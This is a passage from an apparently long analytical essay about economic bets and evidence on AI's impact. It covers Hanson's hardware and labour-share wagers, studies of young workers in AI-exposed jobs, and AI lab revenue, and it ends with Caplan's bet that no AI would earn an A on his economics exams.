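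Hanson's series also excludes buildings. The Bureau of Economic Analysis counts data centres as a type of office structure, so it records spending on building them as construction.

Much of what the series does include has little to do with AI. The industry makes chips, telephones, medical scanners and navigation instruments as well as computers. For 2021, the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2023) attributes only $9 billion of the industry's $184 billion total to computers and peripheral equipment, though that total is lower than the one the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses. Even if American computer makers had produced ten times as much that year, the hardware share would have stayed well below 5%.

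Even if the series covered every purchase, it would measure spending as a share of the economy, while Hanson wrote that automation should increase the quantity of hardware. If the price of computing power halves every three years, buyers who spend the same amount in 2024 as in 2012 get sixteen times as much of it. The series fell between 1997 and 2012, even though American firms were installing far more computing power than ever before. Automation would raise the share only if demand grew faster than prices fell, and Hanson gave no reason to expect this.

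### How close AI investment came to 5%

The obvious fix is to count computer purchases, including imports. American businesses spent $160 billion on computers and peripheral equipment in 2022 and $179 billion in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026). In 2025 they spent $271 billion, about 0.9% of the economy. Hanson's deadline came just before this steepest part of the rise. The value added by American manufacturers, which he bet on, grew only about 3% between 2022 and 2024, less than inflation.

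Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, made a fuller estimate. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) puts investment in computers, data-centre construction and networking equipment at about 1.5% of US output in the first quarter of 2026, up from an average of 0.7% from 2015 to 2022. Juniewicz attributes about 0.8% of output to AI. She projects the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending forward and counts everything above it as AI, then adds data-centre construction from Census figures and her own estimate for networking. Epoch AI acknowledges that the spending above the trend may include ordinary office computers. The estimate could also be too low if companies have cut back on other computers to pay for AI.

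Broader measures give larger numbers, but they also include more that isn't AI. Klein's *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle in the first quarter of 2026 at about $150 billion, or 2% of American output in that quarter, though some of it went on warehouses and on sites abroad. Spending on all information-processing equipment, including telephone networks and office machines, was also about 2% of output in 2025, based on figures in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026). The largest total, in Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble*, is over $1 trillion a year, or roughly 3.5% of output, and covers data centres, computers and all business software. Three quarters of that is software, much of which firms would have bought anyway.

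Hanson would therefore have won on any of these measures, even with an extra year. Official statistics may miss some of the spending, as The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* argues, but they would have to miss more than two thirds of it for Juniewicz's 1.5% to reach 5%.

That could soon change. Spending on computers was 75% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year before, according to the quarterly version of the Bureau of Economic Analysis series. If it kept rising at that rate while the economy grew by 5% a year in money terms, computers alone would pass 5% of output around the end of 2028. But spending may not keep rising that fast. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, after which they would need savings or outside funding to keep up the pace.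 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic can keep growing for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's computing power, but that further scaling after that "would require an economic transformation".

Passing 5% wouldn't prove that such a transformation had begun, because firms build before they know what customers will want. British railway investment reached around 7% of national income in 1847, and many shareholders lost heavily. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to stay within the range of earlier technology cycles even if forecasts for 2027 prove much too low.

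### Whether the bets could have caught a fast takeoff

Hanson's 2014 bets were informative because the people he was answering expected a large increase in automation soon, and he did not. Some of them, like Musk, gave dates. The increase did not come for at least eight years, and Hanson deserves credit for betting money against it.

The same bets are a poor test of what began with ChatGPT because, on Hanson's reading of the deadline, they ended only twenty-five months after its release. If a fast takeoff had started in January 2023, and computing infrastructure had doubled its share of the economy every year from 0.7%, that share would have been 2.8% on 1 January 2025. Hanson would have won in the middle of the fastest investment boom in modern history. He would have lost a bet on purchases only if the deadline were the end of 2025.

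The labour share was even less likely to reach its threshold. Hallquist would still have lost even if it had started 2023 at about 55% and then fallen by five points a year, roughly eight times as fast as in the decade before the bet. The share would have been 45% at the start of 2025 and 40% at the end.

Degrees respond even more slowly. A student who chose computer science in autumn 2023 because of ChatGPT would normally graduate in 2027. It also isn't clear whether a takeoff should raise or lower the number, since teenagers who expect AI to write most software have a good reason to study something else.

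The 5% threshold also required AI to replace a very large amount of work. To reach it, hardware's share of US output had to rise by about 3.4 percentage points. If AI costs half as much as the workers it replaces, and half of that cost is hardware, each extra dollar of hardware corresponds to four dollars of lost wages. AI would then have to replace workers who earn nearly 14% of national output, or almost a quarter of all pay. If machines took over a tenth of all paid work, it would be one of the largest economic events in living memory, but Hanson would still be well ahead in the bet.

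Hanson's wins should therefore hardly change anyone's opinion about language models. Suppose a reader gives even odds to a slow takeoff and a fairly fast one that began in 2023, and thinks Hanson was 99.9% likely to win in the slow case and 95% likely in the fast one. Learning that he won should raise the reader's confidence in the slow case from 50% to about 51%.

People would have learned more from a bet with a threshold nearer the middle of what they expected. Investment in computers was about 0.6% of US output in 2022. If Hanson had offered even odds in 2023 that the share wouldn't pass 1% in 2025, he would have won on the figure for the whole year, 0.9%, and narrowly lost on the figure for the last quarter.

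## The effect of language models on jobs and revenue

Hanson's hardware bets applied a more general argument that if a technology is about to replace a large share of workers, ordinary statistics should already show the start of the change. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk who earns $60,000 with software that costs $10,000. Its software spending rises, its payroll falls, and it produces as much as before with one fewer worker. If many firms do the same, output per worker and AI companies' sales will rise, and clerical employment will fall. Hanson wrote in *Automation*, a post about his own study of the subject, that most revolutions "grow from precursor trends."

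In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, Hanson advised people to watch GDP growth and workforce participation. GDP is the value of everything a country produces, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Machines that did a great deal of people's work would probably raise GDP growth and might lower participation. Both statistics are so broad that only a very large effect would stand out.

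Participation is also an awkward measure of job loss, because a worker who loses her job to a machine and looks for another one still counts as participating. Bharat Chandar, an economist at Stanford, adds in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that most households need wages to live on, so if AI reduced the demand for labour, people might accept lower pay or shorter hours and keep working. The participation rate of Americans of prime working age has been roughly flat for 25 years. Chandar expects it to fall over the next fifty years or so, but mainly because AI will make people rich enough to do without a job. A fall in participation could therefore be good or bad for workers.

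Economists disagree about both the direction and the size of the effect on jobs. The Wall Street Journal surveyed a panel that included Chandar. Everyone who answered expected AI to raise productivity, but five expected a net loss of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected a gain.

### Twenty years of automation before ChatGPT

Hanson had looked for precursor trends before most people had heard of language models. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson 2019), he and Keller Scholl, a graduate student at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, tested which facts about a job predicted its automation rating. They used the O*NET ratings that Hanson had described in his 2019 interview, taking 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of American job were between 1999 and 2019.

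Pay, employment and two published scores of how vulnerable each job was to automation together accounted for about 15% of the variation in the ratings (an R² of about 0.15). The 25 best of 251 other job features in O*NET accounted for about 55%, and once these were in the model, the first group added little. The best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. Another predictor, according to Hanson's post *No Recent Automation Revolution*, was how important it is to repeat the same tasks. Both features apply much more to work on a bottling line than to work in a law office.

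If a new kind of automation had been spreading, the predictors of automation should have changed. Software that recognizes images or handles language would start to automate jobs that conveyor belts couldn't, and the speed of equipment would matter less. Scholl and Hanson found no such change in twenty years, and no significant rise in the average level of automation. They couldn't rule out that the experts' standards had drifted, in which case automation might have risen a good deal without showing in the ratings. The one clear trend was that jobs had become more suitable for automation, enough to raise the expected rating by about a third of a standard deviation. Hanson thought this might be because machines had already taken over neighbouring tasks.

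Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, change in pay or employment. Scholl and Hanson concluded that workers "have little to fear" if an automation revolution does come. The data don't support that conclusion, because they cover a period without such a revolution and so contain no evidence about what one would do to wages. The study also had only 1,505 reports for 832 jobs, fewer than two per job, so the change in a typical job's automation is measured from two ratings at most. Random error in those ratings could easily hide a modest effect on pay.

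The finding that nothing unusual happened before 2019 is more secure because other data support it. A Bureau of Labor Statistics article tracked employment from 1999 in the occupations that writers on automation most often cite as doomed, and found little evidence that job loss had generally accelerated.

In May 2025 Hanson added a note that, according to Scholl, five more years of data didn't change the results much. Those years would extend the series to about 2024. The note gave no figures, and two years after ChatGPT is early to expect a change in a rating that rises only once firms have reorganized the work.

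### Young workers in exposed jobs

Newer studies focus on the occupations whose tasks language models seem best able to do. The best known is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which first appeared in August 2025 and was updated a year later. They used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks.

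Hanson would have predicted their first result. Employment in the sample rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

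The decline comes from firms hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, not from dismissing more of them. Base pay has hardly diverged, though the records leave out bonuses and shares. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on whether people ask its model, Claude, to do a task for them or to help them with it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand over tasks, and was flat or rising where they mainly ask for help.

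Little of this would show up in Hanson's statistics. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. A gap of 21 percentage points for 57% of a tenth of the workforce comes to about 1.2% of all jobs. Even if AI caused the whole gap and the country looked like the sample, some of these young people would have found other work and many of the rest would still be looking for it, so participation would barely move. The study is compatible with Hanson's forecast, but it shows that his chosen statistics could miss a serious setback for one age group.

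Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Occupations exposed to AI tend to employ graduates, so anything that hurt young graduates after 2022 would look like an effect of AI. Young workers' shortfall in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed fifth, was 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut it to 9 points, and to 6 in a second version of the sample, which is too small to distinguish from chance. But the adjustment may also remove some of AI's effect, because if language models are best at what colleges teach, a job's need for a degree is partly a measure of its exposure to AI.

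The pandemic complicates the timing. Exposed jobs, many of which people could do from home, gained 13 points on other jobs by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had reversed the earlier gain by about November 2022. If the decline were only a return to normal, it should have stopped then.

The sample itself raises a larger doubt, because ADP's clients include few very small firms and exposed occupations make up more of the sample than of the national workforce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the survey, small enough that the true gap might have been zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary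 of the update, traces most of the difference to education, health care and public administration, and some of it to revised survey weights. Young people's employment in exposed jobs has probably fallen behind, but the national shortfall may be well below 19%.

### Recent graduates

Recent American graduates have had growing trouble finding work, but several studies suggest that the trouble began too early for language models to have started it.

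Casey Nemecek, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, describes a study that used unemployment insurance records from 2015 to 2024. The risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and then levelled off. The study also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles of recent graduates and found that the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* finds that graduates had been losing their advantage over other workers since the 2010s.

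The Harvard economist David Deming suspects that remote work is behind the fall in junior hiring. He told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall started about six months before ChatGPT's release. The New York Fed found that firms had become less willing to hire new graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, presumably because beginners are harder to train at a distance. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work, their gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. They acknowledge that Lambert and Schindler found from job adverts and online profiles that remote work accounts for much more.

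Unemployment has also risen over the last three years among young people without degrees, who work less often in occupations exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause.

The decline in junior hiring began before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT didn't start it, but AI may still have prolonged it. Remote work or higher interest rates could have reduced junior hiring in 2022, and AI could have reduced it further in 2025, when the models were much better. The unemployment records in the study that Nemecek describes end in 2024, so they can't show whether this happened. Blaming AI for the whole fall since 2022 would still require explaining why part of it came before ChatGPT.

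### What happened to Danish workers who used chatbots

These studies all infer AI's effect from people's occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could observe who used the technology. In late 2024, they and Statistics Denmark surveyed workers in eleven highly exposed occupations, including accounting, software development, journalism and teaching, and received answers from 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. They linked each person's answers to official monthly records of their earnings and hours up to December 2024.

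They then compared changes over time. For example, if chatbot users' earnings had grown by 6% since 2022 and similar non-users' by 5%, the estimated effect would be 1%. The actual estimates were all close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2% on earnings or hours. This held even for people who used chatbots daily and said they gained a lot from them.

Much had changed inside the workplaces. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained people to use them, 93% of workers had tried one and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Some had taken on new tasks, such as checking what a chatbot had written. Humlum and Vestergaard put the average saving at 3% of working time in the 2025 version of the paper, *Large Language Models*.

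Such a small time saving would be hard to detect in national statistics. If half of all workers saved 3% of their time and used it productively, output per worker would rise by 1.5%. Over three and a half years, that would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which often varies by more than that for other reasons. Tawil (2026) reports in *The AI Labor Debate* that some economists, including Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman, nevertheless think AI has begun to affect the productivity figures.

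In Denmark, as in the United States, employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at workplaces that didn't. If chatbots were replacing beginners, one would expect a larger fall at the workplaces that encouraged them.

Chatbot use in the comparison group weakens the comparison. In the survey, about 40% of workers at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots had used one for work anyway. AI could also reduce hiring at firms that don't use it, for instance because they lose customers to firms that do, or because managers expect to need fewer beginners soon. And the records stop at the end of 2024, before companies could buy agents that work through long tasks on their own. The study is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 had little effect on pay or hours, but it provides little evidence about AI's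 effects in 2026.

### How many firms use AI

Low adoption is the simplest explanation for small effects. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes. From December 2025 to May 2026 the share was between 17% and 20%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

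Part of that rise comes from a change in the survey question. The bureau used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services", which leaves out an office manager who drafts emails with it. In November 2025 it began to ask about AI in any business function. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and actual use had matched those plans by the end of June, according to a Federal Reserve (2026) note. So adoption as measured by the old question more than doubled in under two years, but nobody can say exactly how much of the later increase came from more firms using AI rather than from the broader wording.

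Counting firms also gives a hairdresser with two employees the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which used a longer version of the survey, found that the 18% of firms using AI employed 32% of workers. In information, finance and professional services, at least half of very large firms used it. But the paper also found that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

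These figures measure use, not whether AI replaced anyone. If four in five firms don't use AI, flat national statistics are weak evidence about its effects where firms use it heavily. AI is also unlikely to have caused a shortage of jobs across the whole economy when most employers haven't adopted it.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue

AI companies' sales have changed far more than jobs have. These companies usually quote a run rate, which scales sales from the latest month or quarter up to a year. If sales are growing quickly, the run rate is well above the company's sales over the past twelve months.

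OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualized revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) reported the last figure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said its revenue grew from almost nothing to about $100 million during 2023, then to about $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion or more in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic announced annualized revenue of $14 billion.

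The latest figures are less reliable because they come from unnamed sources. Reuters, citing a single source, reported on 17 August 2026 that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported on 29 September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion, but The Business Times had put it at over $40 billion in mid-August. Growth of up to 75% in seven weeks would be extraordinary even for this industry, so the two figures may measure different things.

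| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $2 billion | $6 billion | $20 billion | $70 billion |
| Anthropic | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | $65 billion |
| Combined | $2.1 billion | $7 billion | $29 billion | $135 billion |
| Share of US output | 0.007% | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.4% |
| Kind of source | Company | Company | Company | Unnamed |

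The shares are based on US output rising from about $28 trillion to about $32 trillion a year. They overstate the two companies' contribution to the US economy, since many customers are abroad and the companies pass much of the money on to chip makers and data centres. But they also leave out Google, Microsoft and every other seller of AI.

Both sides can cite this table. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, the two leading companies' combined annualized revenue is less than 0.5% of US GDP, so it is fair to call it "still small". But it has also grown 64-fold since the end of 2023, or six doublings in under three years. On an ordinary scale, a chart of this revenue would show a line near zero that rises sharply at the end, while a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, would show steady, even accelerating, growth.

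Hanson's 2014 bet on hardware treated 5% of output as the threshold for a very large change. To reach it, the two companies would need combined sales of $1.6 trillion a year, about twelve times their present sales. That would take about 3.6 more doublings, ignoring growth in the rest of the economy. The last two doublings took about four months each. At that pace the companies would pass 5% around the end of 2027, while at one doubling a year they would pass it in the spring of 2030.

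Extending the line that far would be rash, because all fast-growing businesses slow down eventually and the next three doublings would need more than $900 billion a year of new spending, compared with $133 billion for the last six. Still, someone who called sales trivial in early 2024 and predicted they would stay so for decades would now have to revise the prediction. A hundred million subscribers at Hanson's figure of $10 a month would bring in $12 billion a year, and the reported total is now eleven times that.

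Revenue gives only a loose idea of how much work AI has replaced, because the amount also depends on how much AI costs compared with workers. Suppose, generously, that American employers account for all $135 billion and spend it only to replace workers. If AI costs half as much as the workers it replaces, it has replaced $270 billion of wages, or about 1.6% of American pay. If it costs a tenth as much, the figure is about 8%. The employment data seem to rule out the second case, and most spending doesn't replace anyone. But low sales still aren't entirely reassuring, because competition could make AI so cheap that it does a great deal of work for little revenue.

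### Statistics that warn too late

Most of the evidence on jobs so far supports Hanson. The main objection is that the evidence would look much the same shortly before a rapid change, because firms spend years trying a technology and rearranging work around it before they need fewer people. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that technology reshapes work "well before it surfaces in earnings or hours". Research adds a further delay, since their data end in December 2024 and the paper came out in March 2026.

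Employment could rise before it falls. *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, describes a theory by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu about jobs whose tasks a firm can easily divide between a person and a machine. At first, AI makes the service cheaper, customers buy more of it, and the firm keeps its staff busy. Once customers have as much as they want, each further improvement lets the firm produce the same amount with fewer people. The post notes that employment of prime-age Americans is close to a record high, but if the theory is right, this is little evidence of what will happen to employment once demand is met.

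The faster AI displaces workers, the less warning employment statistics give. Suppose AI has displaced 0.5% of workers, and normal fluctuations in employment hide any effect below 2%. If the displaced share doubles every year, the effect becomes visible after two years, at 2%, and the share reaches 16% three years later. A government could do something useful in that time. If the share doubles every four months, as the two companies' revenue did recently, the government has only one year between 2% and 16%.

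Hanson can reply that people who ignored the statistics have raised several false alarms, and that earlier indicators exist, such as which factors predict automation. If language models were starting a new kind of automation, the speed of equipment should become a weaker predictor of which jobs machines take over, and features of office work should become stronger ones. That change could show up while total employment was still normal. Hiring of young workers might be another early sign, which is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues named their paper after the canaries that miners used to detect gas.

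### Hanson's job-loss insurance

Hanson's other answer is insurance against mass job loss. A policy bought in advance pays out whether or not anyone predicted the losses.

Ordinary insurance wouldn't work if machines took most jobs, because everyone would claim at once. A fire insurer can pay because only a few of its customers' houses burn down in any year. An insurer against job loss would have to set the money aside beforehand, in assets that would keep their value. Wages would collapse, but factories, land and the companies that owned the machines might be worth more than ever.

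A simple contract, which Hanson's 2025 essay doesn't set out, could work as follows. A fund buys $100,000 of shares in a wide range of companies and issues two certificates. The first entitles its holder to the shares if labour force participation, now about 62% of American adults, falls below 25% by 2045, and the second if it doesn't. If traders put the chance of such a fall at 5%, the first certificate costs about $5,000, and a worker who buys it has $100,000 of cover. An investor who thinks the danger is exaggerated buys the second for about $95,000 and expects a small profit. Neither has to trust the other to pay, which would have spared Hanson his trouble with Hallquist. The first certificate's price would also serve as a daily forecast, long before participation itself moved.

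The cost would be large but not absurd. Giving all of America's roughly 170 million workers this much cover would require $17 trillion of shares, about half a year of national output. Many of the people most at risk couldn't afford $5,000, so a government that wanted everyone covered would have to buy much of the cover for them.

The trigger is harder to word. Participation might fall below 25% because people had become rich enough to stop working, as Chandar expects in the long run, and the insurance would then pay people who didn't need it. Participation might also stay high while millions searched for work that no longer existed, and the insurance would then pay nothing. A contract based on total hours worked or on the labour share would avoid the second problem, though any statistic would leave some cases open to dispute.

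Insurance against the loss of most jobs also doesn't help people who lose theirs early. Tawil recommends that governments try wage insurance, which covers part of the difference in pay when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job. That would suit a slow transition, in which a customer-service agent loses her job while most of her neighbours keep theirs. Hanson's insurance covers a sudden collapse, which he considers unlikely, so it should be cheap.

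## Caplan's bet that no AI would pass his exams

In December 2022, Bryan Caplan's colleague Tyler Cowen was sending him many emails praising ChatGPT, and another colleague, Alex Tabarrok, assured him that AIs could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan tested ChatGPT on his recent labour economics midterm. He expected it to get a C-, the grade he normally gives to students who repeat relevant slogans but understand little.

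ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D on Caplan's scale for that exam, where 25 to 34 earned a D and 60 or more earned an A. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* (Caplan, 2023), published on 9 January, he wrote that the program was versatile but performed like one of his weakest students. He suspected that enthusiasts were showing people only its best answers.

Others thought a D was astonishing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared Caplan to someone who sees a horse play chess and complains that it wins only three games in ten. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, pointed out that ten years earlier a computer usually couldn't give a coherent answer to an economics question, let alone a correct one. Caplan replied that he would be taking victory laps if one of his children had written ChatGPT, but that he couldn't get excited about it yet. He was judging the program by its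 current level rather than, as Barnett did, by how fast such programs were improving.

### The terms

Barnett offered to bet Caplan on whether AI would keep doing badly, and Caplan explained in *AI Bet!* why he accepted. He put the base rate for new technologies "grossly overpromising and underdelivering" at 95% or more. He also thought people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like "mass hysteria".

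By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, which may take each exam only once. Caplan will grade the answers as if a student had written them. If the AI gets an A or A- on at least five of the six, Barnett wins $500, and otherwise Caplan does. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist he and Caplan both accept, who can replace that exam with an earlier one. If the referee excludes more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back.

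Barnett paid his $500 in January 2023. Caplan wrote that the terms already allowed for expected inflation, but he still gained the use of the money for six years. If a win returns Barnett's stake plus another $500, Caplan owes $1,000 if he loses. At 5% interest, the $500 would grow to about $670 over the six years, so Caplan would break even with a 67% chance of losing. The bet could therefore make sense for him even if he thought an AI would probably pass.

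### GPT-4's A

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Barnett gave it the same midterm and graded the answers himself, trying to be as strict as Caplan. He reported a score of 66 out of 100 in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* (Barnett, 2023). He warned that he had never taught labour economics and wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 could win him the bet.

Collin Gray, a reader of Caplan's blog, then ran the exam again with GPT-4 for Caplan to grade. The model scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest in the class.

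| Question | Maximum | ChatGPT, Caplan's marks | GPT-4, Caplan's marks | GPT-4 on another attempt, Barnett's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts and demand for labour | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Krugman on job losses | 10 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licences for car mechanics | 10 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Landsburg on immigration | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and education | 10 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| IQ and the return to college | 10 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
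| Inflation and the minimum wage | 20 | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Immigration and productivity | 20 | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| **Total** | **100** | **31** | **73** | **66** |

GPT-4 got full marks for a question about the economist Paul Krugman, who has written that rising productivity in an industry can easily reduce employment there. Caplan asked whether Krugman considers this a market failure that justifies regulation. Krugman doesn't, because employment rises in other industries and people on the whole become richer. ChatGPT had answered "true", but GPT-4 answered "false" and explained that Krugman sees such losses as a natural result of technical progress. GPT-4 didn't mention the new jobs in other industries. Caplan had criticized ChatGPT for the same omission, so he seems to have graded GPT-4 generously, even though he stood to lose money on the bet.

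GPT-4 did badly on the mechanics question on both attempts. The question was whether car mechanics' wages would definitely rise if the government started to license them and this didn't improve their work. Caplan's answer is yes. Licensing reduces the number of mechanics, but just as many cars need repair and the repairs are no worse, so customers bid up the price. GPT-4 said no, because customers might refuse to pay more for the same quality. That overlooks the shortage, since a driver who refuses to pay more will lose the appointment to someone else. One of Barnett's readers defended GPT-4, arguing that a licence which is very easy to get might not reduce the number of mechanics, in which case "definitely" is too strong.

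GPT-4's two totals are closer than its marks on individual questions. On the credit question, it answered "false" for Gray and "true" for Barnett. Across all eight questions the marks differ by 31 points, but most of the differences cancel out in the totals. The bet gives the AI only one attempt at each exam, so luck could decide a close grade.

Caplan, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me." He had expected perhaps a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam independently had a 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As in six would be 7/64, or about 11%. Caplan now put his own chance of winning at 10–15%, "via luck". By the same arithmetic, that implies about a 90% chance that an AI gets an A on any one exam. The independence assumption is rough, because an AI that does well on one of his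 exams will probably do well on the others, but his opinion had clearly changed a great deal in three months.

He did not concede, and noted that inflation was eroding what he would have to repay.

### A new exam

Caplan at first suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on his blog post, which included the model answers. Friends who knew the field told him it hadn't. To make sure, he gave it an exam from a new course on public policy, for which no earlier exams existed. He published the result on 3 April 2023 in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, and 50 was enough for an A. Caplan compared himself to doubting Thomas, the apostle who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds.

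One question was about a pandemic in which people will lose a million years of life if the government does nothing and 200,000 if it acts. Acting also makes everyone's life 1% worse for a year. Caplan asked how large the population must be before acting does more harm than good. Acting saves 800,000 years of life and takes the equivalent of 0.01 years from each person, so the answer is 80 million people. GPT-4 set up the inequality, solved it and got full marks.

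GPT-4 did worst on a question about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Caplan asked whether it would make sense for an effective altruist, someone who tries to give money where it does the most good, to fund such payments or an experiment with them. GPT-4 answered that the payments might not be the best use of the money, but that an experiment could produce valuable data. Caplan took off five of the fifteen points, partly because he thought the real purpose of an experiment was to show supporters that the policy was foolish. Some readers complained that he was marking GPT-4 down for its politics. They had a point, but GPT-4 got an A despite any such bias.

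### Whether Caplan has conceded

The Guardian interviewed Caplan a few days later for *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023). He had won all 23 of his bets that had come due, mostly by "betting against drama", but said he would probably lose this one. The interviewer suggested that an AI had already met the condition, but GPT-4 had taken only two exams, and Barnett wins only if an AI gets As on five of six.

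Caplan doesn't seem to have conceded since. In October 2024, the typical forecaster on Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) expected him to admit a first loss, on this or any other bet, around January 2025. The question was still open that month. In July 2025, traders on the prediction site Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance on the exam bet, according to the related questions listed on its *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), posted in April 2026, Caplan said AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he didn't concede the exam bet there.

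Caplan has no obligation to concede early. He has sworn a "bettor's oath" to admit defeat and pay promptly when he loses, but he doesn't lose until an AI passes the six exams. He could also still win. He writes the exams and could make them harder, though Barnett could appeal against an unfair one. Caplan's heirs also keep the $500 if either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is settled. Caplan was 51 when he made the bet, and an American man of that age has perhaps a 3% chance of dying within six years, so that clause alone could account for a noticeable part of his 10–15%.

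### Landsburg's exam

Steven Landsburg, a University of Rochester economist whose remark about immigration appeared in Caplan's midterm, got a very different result. He chose nine questions from recent final exams in his second-year course. The older ChatGPT scored zero out of 90, as he reported on 4 April 2023 in *ChatGPT fails economics*. After readers told him to try the newer model, he gave GPT-4 four points in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (Landsburg 2023).

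Caplan's questions usually have an obvious answer that is wrong. In one, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price. You like them equally and have to decide which to buy to do the most good for society. GPT-4 chose the pear, reasoning that competitive markets are efficient. The right answer is the apple, because a monopolist charges more than it costs to grow one more apple, while the price in a competitive industry equals the cost of growing one more pear. If both sell for $1, the pear uses up $1 of labour and land and the apple perhaps 60 cents.

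In another question, the government gives free coffee to 100 identical people who are queuing for cheap raspberries. Each cup costs $1, and the people value it at 75 cents. GPT-4 subtracted the value from the cost and put the total waste at $25. But free coffee attracts more people to the queue, which grows until the extra waiting cancels the benefit of the coffee, so the whole $100 is wasted.

Landsburg made mistakes too. In a question about a town whose grocery shops merge into a monopoly, he answered that four families would leave. With the figures he gave GPT-4, the monopoly would cost each family about $45 a month, and no family values living in the town at more than $25, so all twenty would leave. He later admitted an arithmetic error and said he would never penalize a student for one. GPT-4 made a more basic mistake by using the competitive price for the monopoly.

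The difference between a top mark and 4 out of 90 comes mostly from the choice of questions. Several of Caplan's questions ask what an economist has argued, and on the two about Krugman and Landsburg, GPT-4 got 20 out of 20. On the mechanics and credit questions, where the intuitive answer is wrong, it got 7 out of 20. The older ChatGPT's results varied even more. Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*, gave it a standard American test of introductory economics. It did better than 91% of students in microeconomics and 99% in macroeconomics, a few months after Caplan gave it a D.

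### The bet Barnett lost

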